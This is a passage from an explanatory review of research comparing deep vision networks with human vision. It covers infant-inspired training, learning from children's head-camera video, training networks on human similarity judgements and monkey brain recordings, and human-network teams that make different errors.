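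The developmental training also helped in tests that don't set shape against texture. On scenes arranged to form the outline of an object, the version with the highest shape bias named the hidden shape 36.2% of the time, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training. Under severe noise, blur and simulated bad weather, the balanced version was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network. It also resisted adversarial perturbations better, with accuracy rising from 11% to 39% under one strong attack.

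Some of these gains are stronger evidence than others. The network was trained on blurred pictures, so blur was already familiar, but the training didn't include rain or added noise. The researchers also chose the three versions partly for their shape bias, so the tests with noise and hidden shapes provide more independent evidence.

In the balanced version, each epoch stood for two months, and shape bias was already strong at a simulated 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who show a shape bias by about age two. But the researchers chose two months per epoch after testing values from one to eight, and a different value would have changed the simulated age at the same epoch. Studies of toddlers also usually define shape bias differently, as a tendency to extend a new object's name to other objects with the same shape.

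Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, used a related method, CATDiet, to train a network without labels on videos that circle single objects. Over five stages, the frames changed from nearly grey to full colour and from blurred to sharp. The objective also encouraged similar representations of neighbouring frames, because successive views in a baby's life usually show the same things. A longer version uses CATDiet for the first 30% of training, then switches to ordinary self-supervised training but keeps the part of the objective that links neighbouring frames.

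Cai and colleagues report that CATDiet made networks more robust to image corruption, and that the longer version outperformed ordinary self-supervised training at recognising objects and judging depth. This suggests that a gradual start can help even without labels. CATDiet doesn't imitate the development of contrast sensitivity, which made the largest difference in Lu and colleagues' experiments, so combining the two methods might bring further gains.

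CATDiet uses 30 epochs of training to represent the first year of life, Lu and colleagues' balanced version uses six, and Wang and Varma treated two epochs as a year. The epochs aren't equivalent because the studies used different training sets, but none of these rates is based on how quickly children learn.

### Learning from an infant's surroundings

Infants also look at different things from those in a typical training set. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, studied head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. For eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs, they counted how often each individual object appeared.

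The most common object in a category, such as the infant's own cup, made up 48% of the category's appearances on average, and the three most common made up 78%. But views of the same object varied widely, because the infant might see the cup upright, upside down or half hidden. The researchers call such collections "lumpy" because they contain clusters of similar images with some links between the clusters.

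To test whether this helps learning, they trained three small networks on either lumpy sets of images, which contained many views of a few individuals, or evenly distributed ones. Both kinds of set were the same size, with 3,600 pictures of objects or 1,500 of animal faces. The networks then had to recognise new individuals from the same categories. Every network did better with lumpy training on both kinds of picture, by an estimated 3.8 points overall.

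The gain is small but surprising, because researchers usually expect a more varied set of individuals to work better. The experiment changed both the frequencies and the number of views of the same individual, so the gain may come from the unequal frequencies or from the extra views. The networks weren't trained on the infants' recordings. Ramirez and colleagues say the next step is to vary what infants see and test which new objects they recognise.

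Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on video from cameras worn on children's heads. One version learned from 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking time. Another learned from 132 hours recorded by one child between the ages of 9 and 30 months.

The network receives one complete video frame and 10% of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what things look like, and the few visible pieces of the second show how they have moved. After training the network, researchers can use it to identify an object's pixels without labelled examples. They move one small piece of the object and check which other pixels the network predicts will move too.

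Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, the version trained on all the children's recordings correctly judged which of two points was farther away more than 90% of the time. It also separated objects from their surroundings about as well as several programs trained on outlines drawn by people, though not as well as the best of them. Training on the single child's recordings gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network saw them only once and roughly in the order the child had made them.

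Aw and colleagues measured how much training each ability needed to reach 80% of its total gain. Judging depth took 4.6% of the training, predicting simple physical events 8.7%, tracking motion 17.4% and separating objects 69.8%. Measuring the gain avoids one problem with Raugel and colleagues' half times, which depended on each score's starting value. But Aw and colleagues warn that the order could still change with the difficulty of the tests, and they haven't compared it with the order in children on matching tests.

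The network also came to predict early visual areas before later ones, as DINOv3 did, but again the human brain data came from adults.

This is strong evidence that a network can learn a great deal about physical scenes from a child's amount of video. It doesn't settle Huber and colleagues' question, because the network doesn't name objects. The researchers also designed the procedures that extract depth or objects from its predictions. A child would have to be born with similar procedures or learn them, and the hours of video don't include that learning.

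### What the studies support

The table shows how the main studies bear on the three claims. "Imposed" means the researchers fixed the order in which the network's images changed, so the experiment can't show that networks naturally follow that order.

| Study | Same endpoint | Same order | Same amount of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Against: similar accuracy in some networks, but different errors | Not tested | Against, unless repeated images don't count |
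| Bersch and colleagues | Partial support: networks match adult brain activity | Not tested in networks | Not tested |
| Wang and Varma | Against: people do better | Partial support: four of seven classes improve in both | Not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | Partial support: closer shape bias and robustness | Imposed | Not tested |
| Cai and colleagues | Partial support: greater robustness | Imposed | Not tested |
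| Ramirez and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Indirect support: repeated views help with small sets |
| Aw and colleagues | Not tested directly against people | Predicted, but not compared with children | Support for physical scenes, not for naming |

The claim about the order of acquisition is the least tested of the three. Researchers could give Huber and colleagues' pictures to copies of a network saved during training and check whether the network, like children, learns to recognise aeroplanes well before clocks. They could also calculate κ between each copy and each age group to see whether early copies agree best with young children after accounting for accuracy.

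The order in which a network learns categories would depend on its training pictures. ImageNet contains similar numbers of pictures for most of its labels, while a child may see a cup at every meal and an aeroplane only in a book. A network could therefore learn categories in a different order from children simply because it sees them at different rates. To test this, researchers could train one copy of the network on an ordinary photograph set such as ImageNet, and another on photographs in which each object appears as often as it does in recordings from cameras worn on children's heads. If only the second copy learned the categories in the children's order, the first copy's order would differ because of how often it saw each object, not because of how networks learn.

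## Do networks that see more like people generalise better?

Many rules can label the same training photographs correctly, and ordinary training doesn't favour the rule a person would use. If most photographs of cows show grass, a network can identify cows by the grass. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training images but fails when the coincidence behind it no longer holds. Networks' reliance on texture in cue-conflict images may be one example.

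In a made-up example, system A tells cows from camels by shape, and system B does so by background. The table shows how many photographs each gets right.

| Photographs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cows on grass | 100 | 100 |
| 100 camels on sand | 100 | 100 |
| 100 cows on sand | 100 | 0 |
| 100 camels on grass | 100 | 0 |

If the training photographs all resemble the first two rows, the systems agree on every familiar image, and more photographs of the same kind won't tell them apart. Error consistency (κ) can't either, because there are no errors to compare. Real networks usually mix several rules, so their accuracy on unfamiliar images tends to fall, but not to zero.

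People have no trouble recognising a cow on a beach. If they generalise well because of how they represent images, making a network's representations more human-like should help it generalise too. But people's success might come from something else, such as the variety of their experience. To find out, researchers have to make a network more human-like, keep everything else the same, and test it on unfamiliar images. Training on the spread of labels people give each image and training that imitates infant eyesight both improved generalisation somewhat. Other researchers have used people's similarity judgements or recordings from monkeys' brains.

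### Training on judgements of similarity

In the *odd-one-out* task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) used such choices to train networks. The work, by Google DeepMind and collaborators, appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. The researchers started with THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people. THINGS has only 1,854 pictures, too few to train a large network on directly. When the researchers tried this with two networks, accuracy at learning new categories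 almost always fell, so they used three steps instead.

They began with a "teacher", a large version of the vision-language model SigLIP. They left its weights alone and learned a linear adjustment of its output, so that the similarities between pictures would predict people's choices. For pictures i, j and k with similarities s, the probability that i and j belong together, which makes k the odd one out, is

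exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)].

For example, if the similarity is 2 for the fox and the cat, 1 for the cat and the starfish, and 0 for the fox and the starfish, the starfish is the odd one out with probability 0.67. The adjustment brought these probabilities close to an estimate of how people's choices would divide. It raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and inconsistency among people limits agreement to about 66.7%.

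The adjusted teacher then judged 10 million sets of three ImageNet pictures. Each set had two pictures from one cluster in the teacher's representation and one from another cluster. Finally, the researchers trained other networks, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. They penalised changes to the students' weights, which helped the students retain what they had already learned.

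The students were tested against the judgements of 473 people on new sets of ImageNet pictures. On sets from three broadly different categories, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels agreed with the majority 36.1% of the time before the new training and 67.7% after it. Individual people agreed with the majority of the others 61.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 61.3% without such training.

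The students also generalised better on several tests:

- In *one-shot learning*, a simple classifier learns each category from a single labelled picture, using the network's representations. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On photographs of pets, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate.
- In BREEDS, a classifier learns a category such as "dog" from some breeds and must then recognise others. Every network improved on all four versions of the test.
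- On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and by up to 9.5.

The gains were smaller on corrupted photographs (1.8 points on average) and on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects (1.4 points). SigLIP students got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, gained little accuracy or lost some on such variants of ImageNet.

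When the same networks are tested before and after the new training, their scores on corrupted pictures rise by an average of 1.8 points. The paper also compares an ordinary transformer, which scores 34.3, with one given the new training, which scores 72.3. That 38-point gap is far larger than the average gain, and the lower score comes from another group's survey, so the before-and-after figures are the better guide to the method's effect.

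### How much the human judgements added

The students learned from a teacher model, SigLIP, as well as from human judgements. SigLIP had been trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, so some of the benefit could come from what it learned from those images.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by repeating the procedure without the adjustment to human choices, so the students got the same kind of training from the same teacher but no information from THINGS. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three of the networks agreed with the majority of people on broadly different pictures.

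| Network | Before | Taught by unadjusted teacher | Taught by adjusted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 36.1 | 56.2 | 67.7 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.5 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 68.6 |

For the transformer trained on labels, nearly two thirds of the gain came without human judgements. For DINOv2, the unadjusted teacher made agreement worse, so the human judgements account for all the improvement.

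In one-shot learning, by contrast, the unadjusted teacher already produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the researchers attribute it largely to the teacher and the training method. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant gain, raising accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset.

The human judgements changed the representations a great deal. The researchers picked 200 pairs of pictures on which the two kinds of student disagreed most about similarity, and asked 49 people to rate them. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the student of the adjusted teacher and −0.12 with the student of the unadjusted one. The two students therefore differed greatly, at least on these pairs, in how closely they matched human judgements of similarity, but only slightly in how well they learned from one example.

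The choice of training pictures had a larger effect. Students learned much worse when the researchers drew the three pictures at random instead of taking two from one cluster. Grouping the pictures by ImageNet label worked as well as using the clusters. Any procedure that pulls related pictures together and pushes unrelated ones apart might therefore bring much of the benefit.

For BREEDS, the evidence that human judgements matter is less direct. The teacher model improved after training on the 10 million sets, and some students outperformed it on one version of the test. The researchers suggest that the human contribution is larger here, since a student can't surpass its teacher just by copying it. But the training also groups different breeds of dog together, which is almost exactly what BREEDS rewards. A transformer trained from random weights on these sets alone did about as well as the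 other students on two of the four versions. On one-shot ImageNet learning, where the categories are narrower, it reached about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

### Training on brain activity

A network can also learn from the brain directly. *When computer vision works more like a brain, it sees more like people do* (MIT, 2023) describes one such experiment. James DiCarlo's group trained a network both to name objects and to make the activity of one of its layers resemble recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. The group compared it with a network of similar size that learned only to name objects.

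The layer came to match the recordings better, as intended. It also better matched a second monkey's responses to new pictures, so the network hadn't merely memorised one animal's data. The network was more likely than the comparison network to succeed and fail on the same pictures as people, and it named more adversarially perturbed pictures correctly, although stronger perturbations still caused errors. MIT's account doesn't give the size of these gains.

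The comparison doesn't show that the content of the recordings made the network more robust, because a second task of any kind can act as *regularisation*, a constraint that stops a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. A stricter control would train a network on the same recordings but assign each response to the wrong picture. If that network became just as robust, the extra constraint would explain the gain, but if it became less robust, the original network must have learned something useful from how the neurons respond to particular pictures.

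Later evidence suggests that networks can become more robust without becoming more like the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with recordings from macaque V4 and inferior temporal cortex. These networks were no more similar to the monkey brain than ordinary networks were, although adversarial training had made them much less similar to ordinary networks.

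This means that a robust network needn't be brain-like. It is still consistent with DiCarlo's result, because becoming more brain-like could be one of several ways to become robust. Resistance to adversarial perturbations is also different from generalisation, since adversarial training can make networks worse at handling ordinary distortions.

### When similarity to people doesn't help

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested how well 491 networks learned new categories from a few examples. It also measured how well each network's similarities between pictures matched more than 425,000 human judgements. The networks most like people learned best, but those least like people did better than those in the middle, so more human-like representations did not always improve generalisation.

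They had predicted this U-shaped pattern from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student only by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat than like a lorry?" The student judges similarity differently from the teacher on a share ε of such questions. Each answer then carries

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to 1/C.

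| Share of questions on which they differ | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed, compared with full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

A student who disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can learn quickly by reversing every answer, but one who disagrees half the time learns nothing, because the teacher's answers are unrelated to the student's own sense of similarity.

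The pattern also appeared on unfamiliar images. The table shows average accuracy in percent for the five networks most similar to people, the five closest to average similarity and the five least similar. It uses the measure that gave the largest differences.

| Test images | Most like people | Average | Least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead networks) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
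| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

The theory may not explain the pattern. It predicts the worst learning at 50% disagreement, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured each network's distance from the average of the 491 networks, which may not be at 50%. A network would also have to judge similarity backwards to benefit from strong disagreement, for example by treating two cats as less alike than a cat and a lorry. The least human-like networks more likely represent images in some other useful way. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, so this one design could account for much of the upturn.

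The averages in the table also don't correct for the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. With that correction, the relationship between few-shot learning and distance from the average remained but was modest, accounting for about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that resembling people is often sufficient for learning from few examples, but not necessary. Even the claim that it is often sufficient is uncertain, because they compared finished networks, and whatever made some of them human-like may also have made them good learners.

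Making a network more human-like can also make it less useful. In earlier work, Muttenthaler's group compared an adjustment aimed only at matching people's broad similarity judgements with gLocal, which also preserved each picture's nearest neighbours. The first matched the judgements slightly better but did worse on other tasks. gLocal kept or slightly improved performance, according to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025). A network can therefore lose fine distinctions that people's broad judgements don't require, such as the difference between two similar birds.

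Changes that raise accuracy do not always make networks more human-like. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger augmentation usually improved vision transformers' classification but reduced their agreement with people's perception of distorted pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues' largest transformer also matched people's similarity judgements less well than their smallest at first, but it caught up after the new training. Larger models' poorer match with people may therefore come from the usual training objective rather than size itself.

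Part of the benefit of human-like representations may come from the tests themselves, because people chose the categories in all of them. A network that groups pictures as people do has an advantage in learning those categories. This advantage is useful in a program that sorts photographs for people, but it doesn't show that human representations are better in general. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding and drug design as examples of problems where a network should reflect physical laws rather than human intuitions.

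An experiment could separate these explanations by training copies of one network on three sets of similarity judgements: people's, another accurate network's, and people's judgements assigned to the wrong pictures. All three copies would see the same pictures and receive the same number of judgements. The researchers would then measure each copy's accuracy on unfamiliar images and its κ with people. The inference would gain strong support if the copy trained on people's correctly matched judgements generalised best and also made the most human-like errors.

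### Teams that make different mistakes

Even if human-like networks generalised better, some differences would still be useful, because a network and a person who make different errors are less likely to both be wrong. Suppose a network mislabels 150 of 1,000 pictures and a person mislabels 180. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.15 × 0.18 × 1,000 = 27 pictures, so at least one of them is right on 973. If the person misses every picture the network misses, at least one of them is right on only 850, the same number the network gets right alone.

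*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such teams on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs. Crowd workers had given each picture three labels, which were right about 82% of the time. The researchers trained networks on 40,000 of the pictures with these labels, using 13 methods designed to cope with labelling mistakes. On the other 10,000, the networks were right 84.5% to 90.0% of the time, more often than the crowd workers.

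The table shows the results, in percent, of pairing a network that has 85.0% accuracy with a partner. The "ideal" column counts a picture as correct if either the network or its partner was right, which no real system could achieve without already knowing the answers. In the "simple rule" column, the partner's answer replaces the network's whenever the network's confidence is low.

| Partner | Partner alone | Ideal | Simple rule |
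|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 81.9 | 95.8 | 90.1 |
| Majority of three people | 91.0 | 97.1 | 93.2 |
| Best second network | up to 90.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

One person was a better partner for the first network than a second network that was eight points more accurate than the person. The ideal figures imply an error overlap (κ) of about 0.1 between the first network and the person, and about 0.56 between the two networks. The second network was wrong on about 10% of the pictures, and the first network was also wrong on three quarters of those.

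The simple rule works because the networks' confidence was only weakly related to whether a person would be right. When a network had low confidence, other networks tended to fail as well, but people were only slightly less accurate than usual. However, pictures that people were slow to label or disagreed about were also hard for networks, so a network would be less help to a person who was unsure.

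Liu and colleagues conclude that teams of a person and a network outperform people alone, networks alone and pairs of networks. This holds if "people alone" means one person. Three people who voted without a network were right 91.0% of the time, slightly more often than the person and network in the table. The best network, which was right 90.0% of the time by itself, reached 92.7% with one person, beating the three people with less human work. The researchers seem to have chosen the confidence threshold using the same pictures they used to measure the result, which could make the simple rule look slightly better than it is.

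It is less clear that these teams benefit from a difference in perception, though the paper's title suggests they do. If three people who are each right about 82% of the time made independent errors, their majority would be right on about 92% of the pictures. The actual figure was 91.0%, so the crowd workers' errors were nearly independent. Shared human perception would make people miss the same pictures, whereas haste and carelessness would produce scattered errors like these. Scattered errors help a team just as much as a difference in perception would, but more careful people would make fewer of them. These people would be more accurate partners, but their remaining errors might fall on the hardest pictures, which networks also tend to miss.

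Training a network to be more human-like might make it a less useful partner for a person, because its errors would overlap more with the person's. It could also make networks less useful to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks with different objectives had much more similar representations after learning from the same adjusted teacher, which could undo the advantage of combining them. They didn't measure whether the networks' errors also became more alike.

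Conversely, Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with human-like errors could replace the person in a team with an ordinary network, even if it was less accurate on its own. For this to work, the human-like network would have to be right on many of the pictures that ordinary networks miss, and copying people's similarity judgements may not achieve this.
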